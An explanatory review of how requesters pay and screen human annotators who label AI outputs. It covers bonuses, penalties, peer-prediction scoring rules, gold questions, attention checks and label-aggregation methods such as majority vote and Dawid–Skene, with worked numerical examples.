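A Google DeepMind experiment comes closer to the work that annotators do for AI companies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to research whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They tested a bonus on 280 sentences for which an automated fact-checker had low confidence. Some raters received only their hourly pay, while others could double it if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

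Raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The bonus also did not help raters who were shown search results and evidence gathered by the AI. They were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it.

This bonus was large enough to notice. One possible explanation is that the raters on flat pay were already making an effort. Both groups had read why fact-checking matters, passed a quiz on the instructions, and been told that quality was more important than quantity.

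The pass mark may also have discouraged people. Raters in an earlier round completed about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 or more of 25 right. Raising accuracy to 75% would increase the chance to about 38%, but a rater who doubts they can improve that much has little reason to try.

The bonus may have helped on harder sentences. When the automated fact-checker was wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.4% of the time without the bonus and 67.1% with it. Since overall accuracy barely changed, they must have done about the same or slightly worse on the other sentences. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.049), and Jain and colleagues made several comparisons, so the result needs replication.

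Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found no consistent effect of a performance bonus among 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used base pay plus a bonus for preference comparisons, but only on pairs where a reward model predicted with more than 90% confidence which response people would prefer. This makes accuracy easier to score but excludes pairs with no clear favorite.

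### Taking money away

People often care more about losing money than about gaining the same amount, so a penalty might work better than a bonus. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the bonus between two picture tasks. Cutting it from 32 cents to 4 cents led workers to find 0.76 fewer differences on the second task than workers who stayed at 32 cents. Raising it from 4 cents to 32 cents led them to find only 0.30 more than workers who stayed at 4 cents. A smaller bonus isn't quite a penalty, though, because the worker hasn't yet earned the money.

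Shaw and colleagues did test penalties. Ho and colleagues note that only one of the four performance-based schemes in that experiment produced results significantly different from the control group's. That scheme penalized workers for disagreeing with other workers, who could themselves have been wrong. The difference might also have been due to chance, because the experiment tested so many schemes.

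A penalty can also discourage guessing if annotators can say they don't know. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) used such a scheme in a study of explanations written by AI models. Participants earned $2 for ten items, plus 10 cents for each correct answer and minus 10 cents for each wrong one. Choosing "unsure" cost nothing. An answer with probability *P* of being right earns 10*P* − 10(1 − *P*) cents on average, so it pays to answer whenever *P* is above 50%.

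For a dangerous medical answer, a requester might prefer no label to one that is only 55% likely to be right. Raising the penalty to 20 cents would make answering worthwhile only when *P* is above two-thirds. *Believing without Seeing* also kept the bonus total from falling below zero, so mistakes could not reduce base pay. This is fairer to participants, but someone who hasn't earned any bonus yet can guess without risking a loss, and a coin toss on the first item earns 5 cents on average.

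### Bonuses with a vague rule

Workers can do better when they are slightly unsure what they must do to earn a bonus. Ho and colleagues told one group that they needed to find five typos, and another that they needed to find 25% of the typos found by other workers. The article had 20 typos, so the second target was never more than five, yet the second group found 1.9 more typos on average. They didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe.

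Those workers still knew they had to find typos. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested bonus descriptions that sometimes left people unsure what a good answer was. They asked 1,135 workers to read ten tweets each and choose the main emotion the author had felt. Everyone earned $0.50 and could get a $0.10 bonus, which the instructions described in one of six ways. To earn the bonus, some workers had to satisfy experts or professors, while others had to agree with other workers or simply "demonstrate an additional effort".

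The wording made no significant difference on easy tweets. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic tweets, asking for additional effort produced the lowest agreement between workers, and promising to reward answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel" produced the highest. It's not obvious how workers would deliberately follow that second instruction.

It is also unclear whether the labels got better. Madjiheurem and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was popular among all the workers in the experiment, and did not ask the people who wrote the tweets what they had felt. If the description of a bonus mentions agreement, workers might choose the answer they expect others to choose. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment shows only that some descriptions of the bonus led to more agreement than others.

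### Do bonuses crowd out pride?

Some economists and psychologists argue that small payments can weaken people's existing motives, an effect called crowding out. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), described by Ho and colleagues, in which college students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but students offered a very small one did worse than students offered nothing. Perhaps the unpaid students tried out of pride or duty, while the tiny payment made the test feel like a badly paid job. Very large rewards can also worsen performance, as they did in experiments by Dan Ariely and others that Yin and colleagues cite.

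Annotators already work for pay, so a bonus may change their motives less than it changed the students'. Ho and colleagues found that a five-cent bonus did little good, but they reported no harm from it. They also cite Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 papers, which found that performance pay improved average results on tasks where effort helps. In the DeepMind experiment, raters had read that their work was important, and the bonus did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

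The experiments were short, so bonuses could still crowd out intrinsic motivation among annotators who do the work for months and take pride in it. A doctor who reviews medical answers may also react differently from someone looking for typos. Still, the evidence gives requesters more reason to avoid trivial bonuses than substantial ones.

A bonus can also encourage annotators to guess what the requester wants. In the second part of their study, Mitra and colleagues asked workers who had passed the reading test and the training to judge how credible tweets were, and compared their answers with those of three librarians. A bonus for matching the majority led to more agreement with the crowd than any other scheme, including a bonus for giving the most plausible answer. But no scheme produced significantly more agreement with the librarians.

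*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human–AI decision-making, warns that a large bonus may not improve the work. It recommends choosing a performance measure that reflects the real goal of the task, and suggests open-ended questions for subjective decisions. For the warfarin question, the requester could ask the contractor to explain why one answer is safer, but someone who knows about the drug would have to score the explanation.

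## How can careful work be rewarded when no right answer is known?

A requester without gold questions can still pay for careful work by comparing annotators' answers. It is hard to design a comparison that doesn't reward annotators for all giving the same lazy answer. Payment rules that attempt this are called peer prediction. In theory, the best of them make careful, honest work the most profitable choice, but few experiments have tested them on people, and the results are mixed.

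### Why simple agreement bonuses fail

The simplest rule pays two annotators whenever they give the same label. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish (2004) used it in a game in which two strangers saw the same image and scored if they typed the same word. This rule can discourage precise answers, as Lehmann (2024) illustrates with a picture of a lynx in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

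The problem with paying a bonus for agreement gets worse when one label is much more common than the other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of messages in which only 5% are toxic. Suppose careful annotators label any message correctly 90% of the time. Two of them agree on 82% of messages (0.9² + 0.1²). Someone who marks everything "not toxic" without reading agrees with a careful annotator 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Two people who do this always agree, so the bonus pays most to annotators who miss every toxic message.

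### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, discuss the same problem using eBay as an example. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, so a bonus for matching the next buyer tempts her to hide her complaint. They propose using her report to predict what another rater will say, and paying her according to how accurate that prediction is.

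In their example, half of all products are good. Buyers are satisfied with good products 85% of the time and with bad ones 45% of the time. If one buyer is satisfied, the next buyer of the same product has a 71% chance of being satisfied, compared with 54% if the first is dissatisfied. The requester works out these probabilities, so the buyer only has to report her experience. Her score is the logarithm of the probability, calculated from her report, of what the other buyer said.

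A dissatisfied buyer who reports honestly can expect a score of 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46, or −0.69. If she claims to be satisfied, she can expect 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29, or −0.75. She therefore does better by reporting honestly, even though the next buyer will probably be satisfied. The requester can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores until they also compensate for effort.

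This works only if the other rater is honest too. If everybody reports "satisfied" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest raters average. The requester also has to know in advance how common good products are and how buyers react to them. A company collecting opinions on a new model's answers is unlikely to know how common good answers are and how raters react to them.

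Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets this information from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. People earn money for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part of the score is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who gave this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

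where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of annotators choose the safe answer to the warfarin question, but the average prediction was 15%. Choosing the safe answer earns ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and choosing the dangerous one earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The minority earns more. The idea behind this is that people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each person can expect their own sincere answer to beat the average prediction.

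The original version needs many people to answer each question, but preference datasets often have only a few labels per comparison. Lehmann describes later versions that work with as few as two people, but annotators still have to answer an extra question about every item.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid the extra question by using the fact that annotators label many items. Two annotators who always give the same label agree just as often on different items as on the same item. Careful annotators agree more often on the same item. The score is therefore

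$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree across different items})$$

Suppose 70% of labels are "good", and two careful annotators agree on 80% of the items they share. If we compare one annotator's label on one item with the other's label on a different item, both are "good" 49% of the time and both are "bad" 9% of the time, so they match 58% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

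If both annotators always answer "good", they agree 100% of the time on either comparison and score zero. If only one of them does, they agree 70% of the time on either comparison and still score zero. Tossing a coin that lands on "good" 70% of the time also scores zero, because the two then agree 58% of the time on either comparison.

The score also rises in proportion to effort. Against a careful partner, an annotator with effort share θ averages 0.22θ, so each careful judgement adds 0.22 points on average. In the earlier example, a careful judgement took extra time worth 62.5 cents, so the requester would have to pay 62.5/0.22 cents, or about $2.84, per point to cover it. If the partners are careful on only half of their items, each careful judgement adds half as many points and the rate has to double.

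Luck strongly affects the score for any one item. Two annotators who disagree on the shared item, but whose answers to two different items happen to match, score −1. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that nobody owes money, but at $2.84 a point, that would add $2.84 to a task that currently pays 50 cents. It would probably be cheaper to average the scores over a large batch, where most of the bad luck cancels out.

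Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that an annotator earns the most by being careful and honest if everyone else is, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays annotators more. The proof assumes two possible labels, that annotators don't know whom the requester will compare them with, and that someone who makes no effort can only guess at random. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the method to more than two labels with a rule called correlated agreement, which counts two labels as agreeing if they appear on the same item more often than chance would predict. A 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale might therefore count as agreeing.

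### Removing what a language model could have answered

An annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot breaks the assumption about random guessing. Copied answers take almost no effort, yet they vary from item to item and match other copied answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the requester also collect a language model's answers, group the items by the model's answer, and do the subtraction separately within each group.

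To continue the example, suppose the model says "good" on 70% of the items. Careful annotators say "good" on 85% of those items and on 35% of the others, and pairs of them agree 80% of the time in both groups. Assume also that anyone who copies gets exactly the same answers as the requester.

| Pair of annotators | Original score | Score after sorting by the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.22 | 0.115 |
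| One careful, one copying | 0.21 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.42 | 0 |

Under the original rule, a copier scores almost as much as a careful annotator, and two copiers score nearly twice as much. After sorting, a copier scores zero, because they give every item in a group the same label. The careful annotators' score also falls by about half, because sorting removes everything their judgement shares with the model's.

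Real copiers may use a different model from the requester's, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues consider two assumptions about this. The stronger one is that once the requester has its own model's answer, a copied answer adds almost no information about the truth or about other copied answers. If so, no form of cheating gains much, even blending one's own judgement with the chatbot's. The weaker assumption is that, after sorting, careful annotators still have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with careful annotators. That is enough to deal with people who judge some items honestly and copy or guess the rest.

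They tested both assumptions on two datasets with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One dataset has 3,459 social media comments, each labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic by five Mechanical Turk workers. The other has 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The stronger assumption failed because even separate answers from the same model still had something in common after sorting. The weaker one generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. In the comparisons, GPT-4's labels had more in common with human labels before sorting than two experts' labels had with each other, but sorting by a second set of GPT-4 answers reversed this.

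Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label on 90% of items. The table shows how well three scores separated the cheaters from the original annotators. A value of 1 means every original annotator outscored every cheater, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In one simulated crowd in ten, the value was below the number in brackets.

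| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Sorting made little difference on the social media comments but a large difference on preferences, the labels that matter most for RLHF. In most cases, the requester needed the model's answers for only half of the items to beat ordinary correlated agreement. When there were few copiers, or when they all used different models, older statistical methods did well without sorting or the model's answers.

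These results are about catching cheaters. Nobody's pay depended on the score, so the results don't show whether it would make anyone more careful. The simulated copiers were also unusually easy to define, since they copied every answer. Some of the original annotators may themselves have been careless or cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is.

### Shared shortcuts and lone experts

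Even without a chatbot, annotators can find a shortcut that varies from item to item, such as always picking the longer response. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always clicking "A", but it still rewards this shortcut. Suppose the requester shows the two responses in random order, so that half of all labels are "A", and scores each pair of annotators by how often they agree on the same item minus how often their labels match across different items. Careful pairs who agree 80% of the time score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, while pairs who always pick the longer response score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

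Sorting by a model's answers helps correct for annotators who simply pick the longer response, but only if the model also favors long responses. Otherwise, this shortcut looks like human insight that the model lacks. Honest mistakes can cause the same problem. If a language model correctly flags a warfarin risk that most annotators don't know about, the annotators' shared preference for the warm but dangerous answer counts as information the model's answers don't provide, and the score rewards it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method could reward the wrong agreement where models are much better judges than people. The models they tested are now old, so this limit probably applies to more tasks than it did in 2025.

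Scoring annotators by agreement can penalize one who knows more than the others. Suppose that on 90% of items she is as good as her careful peers and agrees with them 80% of the time. On the other 10%, she knows something they don't and agrees with them only 10% of the time. Her overall agreement falls to 73%, and her score falls from 0.30 to 0.23. She would earn more on those items by giving the answers she expects from the others. Bayesian truth serum can protect her if enough people share her knowledge to make her answer more common than the group predicted, but not if she is the only one who has it and the group expected a few people to disagree.

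### What happens when people play together?

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested an early form of peer prediction on 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers. Players imagined trick-or-treating at one of two houses that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown compared the players' claims to decide how much to pay them. Players couldn't talk to one another, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims.

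In the first version, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, while members of a group that always claimed to have M&M's would each get $1.50. By the last round, about 46% of the groups had settled on claiming M&M's, and 5% or fewer on telling the truth. Gao and colleagues then tried payments that made unanimous lying unprofitable. Very few groups settled on lying, but none settled on honesty either. Many players seemed to answer almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. When players got a flat $0.90 a round and played alone, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

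This is a warning against offering clever incentives to people who would have been honest anyway. But flat pay had an advantage in this game that it wouldn't have in most annotation, because naming the sweet in your hand takes no effort, while checking a medical answer does. The payments also didn't subtract chance agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does. Under that rule, a group that always claimed M&M's would have earned nothing.

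Comparing annotators' answers with those of someone trustworthy may be a better defence. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is even a small chance that a reliable, honest person has judged each item, everyone working carefully is essentially the only stable outcome. Karger and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Lehmann describes, tried something similar with 1,284 people on Prolific. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with a proven record. This group was significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what actually happened.

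### Do annotators understand the rule?

An incentive can't work as intended if people don't know what it rewards. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these rules is "limited and generally weak", mainly because most of them are too complicated to explain. Most experiments on Bayesian truth serum tell people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining how the scoring works.

That message does change what people say. In a study by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who were asked how much of their earnings they would donate promised 77% on average, while those who had to hand over the money gave 44%. People who had been told that honesty would pay promised 47%. Lehmann also counts one of Shaw and colleagues' fourteen incentive schemes as a success for this message. But a requester could get the same effect by giving the message without using the scoring rule. The message may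 also be false, since honesty is only sure to pay best if the others are honest too. Annotators who work on a platform for months might find that out.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, also described by Lehmann, did explain the payments in full. People had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do an extra unpaid task to draw a marble and learn more. Those paid according to other people's choices did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, but fewer than those paid for finding the right box. The extra effort made their answers more accurate. This is the clearest evidence that comparing people with their peers can make them work harder, but the task was artificial and had a definite answer.

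There is little evidence from ordinary work. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several rules to three million grades that students on the edX platform had given one another, but this was a simulation, so it couldn't show how the students would have responded to the payments. Lehmann cites two studies that used a rule of this type with real participants. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) studied students grading each other's work, and Timko and colleagues (2023) studied online workers answering questions about themselves. Both found a small but significant improvement in quality, although it isn't clear how well the participants understood the rule. Neither study involved preference comparisons.

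## Do hidden test questions, attention checks and majority votes catch careless labels?

Requesters usually test people before hiring them, hide questions with known answers in the work, time the work, and take a majority vote among several annotators, rather than use peer prediction. These controls work fairly well against people who click at random, but much less well against people who are careful only when it affects their pay, or who all make the same mistake.

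### Testing annotators before they start

A qualification test removes people who can't do the task or don't read the instructions. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers on judging summaries of articles. All had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, each worker judged three summaries on six points, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. With the last summary, a highlighted instruction told them to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 workers missed it. Only 26 of the 200 did well enough to continue, and 12 of those finished about an hour of further work. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12.

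Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, comparing pairs of summaries. They agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 against 0.08 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). But on 50 sampled questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, and the confidence interval, −0.61 to 0.65, was too wide to show whether the selected workers were any good. GPT-4's correlation with the same experts was 0.83.

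Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, found that workers given a harder qualification test labelled more accurately afterwards, whether the real task was easy or hard. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status, a badge for a good record, did well on the easy task, but on the hard task they did worse than workers who had passed a test.

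A qualification test also measures workers' effort only while they are trying to qualify. One worker who passed Zhang, Mille and colleagues' test submitted most of the later tasks in less time than people usually need to read the article.

### Attention checks and gold questions

Requesters put checks inside the work to see whether annotators stay careful. An attention check tells the annotator which answer to give, as the highlighted instruction did. It detects people who don't read the item at all, but it can't show whether they think about the ordinary items, because anyone who reads it knows it is a check. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) points out that language models can answer typical attention checks, so passing one doesn't prove that a person was reading.

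Gold questions are harder to spot because they look like the rest of the work. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, call them the most commonly used quality check in crowdsourcing. They say a good set should have unambiguous answers spread evenly over the options, resemble the ordinary questions, and rarely show the same worker a question twice. Such a set is expensive because experts usually have to write the answers, and the requester then pays annotators for labels it already has.

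Most research on gold questions is about multiple-choice tasks, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). Preference comparisons also have a fixed set of answers, but often no single correct one.

### Working just hard enough to pass

In the earlier bonus example, the annotator guessed on about 15 of the 100 items because the pass mark allowed two mistakes. Adding more gold questions doesn't remove the temptation to guess. Suppose the pass mark is 85% and an annotator accepts a 96% chance of earning the bonus. She needs to be right about 93% of the time with 20 gold questions, 90% with 100, and 87% with 1,000. A longer test measures her accuracy more precisely, so she can aim closer to the pass mark at the same risk of failing.

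*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves that this happens quite generally. In its simplest case, the score on each gold question varies around the annotator's effort level θ with a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator gets a bonus *B* if the average of *n* scores reaches the pass mark τ. The expected extra pay per unit of extra effort is then

$$B\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

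This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark. With 100 gold questions, an annotator working 0.3 above the pass mark gains only about 1% as much from extra effort as one working exactly at it, so she eases off until the gain is just worth the extra effort. As *n* grows, the curve narrows and her effort moves towards τ.

The requester can respond by raising the pass mark to just below the quality it wants, but then an annotator who works at that quality will sometimes fail through bad luck. If her effort were fixed comfortably above the pass mark, her risk of failing would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, *n*. With a strategic annotator, the pass mark has to stay close to her effort, so the risk falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

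Suppose 100 gold questions leave a 1% risk of failing someone who deserves the bonus. Cutting that risk to 0.1% would take 150 questions at the exponential rate and about 5,400 at the slower rate. The paper also proves that no pass-or-fail test can guarantee a rate faster than the slower one across all the cases the paper covers. This extends Liu and colleagues' result on bonuses to gradual carelessness, such as written answers that get slightly worse.

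The theory assumes that annotators know how their effort affects their chance of passing. Many data workers don't know what the platform is scoring, so few can calculate how little effort would be enough. Some probably work harder than they need to, and others may give up because they don't know what standard they have to meet.

### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

The same paper uses its model to derive two criteria for gold questions. Their answers should be highly certain, because a wrong answer to a 50–50 question is weak evidence of low effort. The questions should also have the same format and distribution as the ordinary items, so that annotators treat both alike.

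To find such questions cheaply, the paper uses a reward model. If the model predicts that people will prefer response A with probability *p*, the certainty of the pair is

$$c = 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A pair with *p* = 0.99 has a certainty of 0.98, and one with *p* = 0.55 has a certainty of 0.10. The requester takes the most certain pairs, preferably a few tens to a hundred, and can ask experts to remove bad ones. The paper reports a test of this method on six preference datasets with a Skywork reward model. On most of the datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain 10%.

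That doesn't make the recorded preference right. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who like warm answers with bullet points could be very certain that the dangerous warfarin answer is better. If that pair were used as a gold question, a pharmacist who chose the safer answer would lose the bonus. So the expert review matters, and the experts need to know the subject.

The paper then tested its questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. One pair answered a question about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response said there were no legal ways, and the other suggested several. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the attention check and gave the response to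 select.

| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both checks | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The accuracy figures are for the other seven pairs. Gold questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, but the two gaps differ by only about four points, which could well be chance with 45 people in each group. Two checks are also very few, since someone tossing a coin would pass both a quarter of the time.

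The experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* can't support the paper's suggestion that its gold questions had a stronger influence on how annotators behaved. Everyone got the same base pay and the same offer of a bonus, worth half the base pay, for passing the checks. No group worked without checks or without a bonus, so there is nothing to compare the annotators' effort with. People who choose the safer response on two pairs will tend to do so on seven similar ones, even if the checks changed nobody's behaviour.

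### When workers recognise the gold questions

Once annotators can recognize a gold question, it no longer shows how carefully they label the other items. Gold sets are small, so each question goes to many workers and appears more often than an ordinary item. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pool information about what they have seen can identify the likely gold questions from this repetition alone.

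They simulated the effect using records from two real jobs in which workers classified sentences by political topic. The simulated workers answered suspected gold questions as well as the real workers had, and answered the rest at random. In some conditions on the first job, the simulated workers had to answer only a fifth of the items properly. On the second job, which had 76,183 judgements, they had to answer about half properly. In both cases, their average score on the gold questions stayed above the 70% cut-off, so the requester would have considered the workers acceptable even though about half or more of their labels were random.

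The simulation assumed that every worker took part, and identifying the gold questions takes longer with fewer participants. Checco and colleagues estimate that one remedy, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4%, would add 54% to what the requester spends on the crowd. Keeping the same workers for longer may be cheaper, because a few prolific workers see fewer repeated gold questions in total than many short-term ones.

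Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, the same three researchers gave workers a tool that flagged likely gold questions. The workers spent more time on the flagged items but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. They may have cared about the work or distrusted the tool. It would be risky to expect the same from annotators who are short of time and know that their jobs depend on the flagged items.

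### Speed and fatigue

Completion times are free to collect and don't require a known answer. A label submitted before anyone could have read the item is almost certainly careless, but less extreme times are a poor guide to carelessness. When Zhang, Mille and colleagues filtered unscreened workers, keeping only those who had spent long enough to read the article and had finished at least three tasks, agreement hardly changed.

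Fast workers may be good at the job. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024) reported in *Improving User Behavior Prediction* that workers with Masters status took 378 seconds on average to complete a grammar-rating task, while ordinary workers took 1,336. Slow workers, on the other hand, may have taken a break during the task.

Ng and colleagues also tried to use such signals to train better models. They wanted to predict whether players of the board game Diplomacy would believe a message from another player. Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 11,366 sentences for four features, such as whether the sender was building rapport. A separate model learned to predict each feature, and a further model, an ensemble, combined the four predictions. Before combining them, Ng and colleagues multiplied each prediction by a number describing the workers who gave the labels. The number could be the time they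 took (a sign of speeding), the total number of tasks they had done (a sign of fatigue), or how often they agreed.

They report that adding this information improved the ensembles by 14% on average, and by 12% on a second dataset of Reddit comments. The results for three of the Diplomacy models show where the improvement came from. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the rare and common outcomes equally.

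| Model | No worker data | Number of tasks | Time taken | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.380 | 0.445 | 0.487 | 0.553 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.553 |
| BERT | 0.487 | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.466 |

About 95% of the messages had the same outcome, so a model that always predicted that outcome would score 0.487. Using time taken raised the two older models, CNN and LSTM, to roughly that score, while using the number of tasks left them below it. Only using agreement raised them clearly above it. BERT, the most modern of the three, did not improve with any of these signals. This is weak evidence that speed and fatigue signals help, and no evidence that they would improve a current reward model.

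Fatigue may still be real. Workers who had done more tasks agreed less with others (correlation −0.44), while time taken was almost unrelated to agreement (0.04). *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over seven batches and found that they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a requester could watch for such runs at no cost. The repeated items that Liu and colleagues propose would also expose an annotator who had started to click at random.

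### Majority vote and Dawid–Skene

A requester can collect several labels for each item and use the majority label, without having to identify careless annotators. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five, it is right 94.2% of the time.

Majority vote counts every annotator's label equally. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions under which no other method can do better, but those conditions don't always hold. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, the best-known alternative, estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly.

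Suppose half of a set of messages are toxic. One annotator is right 95% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first marks a message as toxic and the other two mark it as harmless. The majority says harmless, but the odds that the message is toxic are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 8.4 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 89%. The reliable annotator outvotes the other two.

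The requester doesn't know these error rates in advance, so the method estimates them from the labels. It can begin by treating the majority vote as correct and counting how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item, as in the example. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the equations.

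Dawid–Skene also estimates separate error rates for each true label. Someone who marks every message as harmless without reading gives that label equally often to toxic and harmless messages, so their label doesn't affect the method's estimate of whether a message is toxic. In simulations with three labels per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority vote 85.4%. When the annotators' errors depended on the true label, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%.

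A related method, MACE, assumes each annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. Zhang, Mille and colleagues used it to filter their unscreened workers. The strictest setting raised agreement to 0.75 but removed so many workers that 12 of the 30 tasks had no labels left.

All of these methods assume that each item has a true label. But groups of people may disagree systematically about questions such as whether a post is hateful, as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). A majority vote then discards the minority's opinion as if it were a mistake.

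### Easy questions and shared mistakes

Gold questions need answers that are certain, so they are usually easy, which can make it hard to tell annotators of different ability apart. GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^−αβ). On an easy item with β = 2, annotators with abilities of 2 and 4 are right 98% and almost 100% of the time, so it would take a great many such items to distinguish them. On a harder item with β = 0.5, they are right 73% and 88% of the time.

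Effort can vary between items too. The usual model gives an annotator one effort share θ for the whole batch, but annotators can see which items are short and obvious and which would take ten minutes of reading. An annotator who judges the short, obvious items carefully and guesses on the long ones will do very well on the gold questions. If she learns that the gold questions are never hard, she can do this without risking her bonus.

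Collecting more labels doesn't help if annotators make the same mistake. Suppose each contractor has a 70% chance of picking the dangerous answer to the warfarin question. A single label is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 92% of the time.

Dawid–Skene can make this worse. If three annotators label the same pairs and two of them always pick the longer response, those two are always in the majority. The first round of the method therefore gives them perfect scores and lowers the careful annotator's score whenever she disagrees. Later rounds start from those scores and reach the same result. The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and a shared shortcut breaks that assumption.

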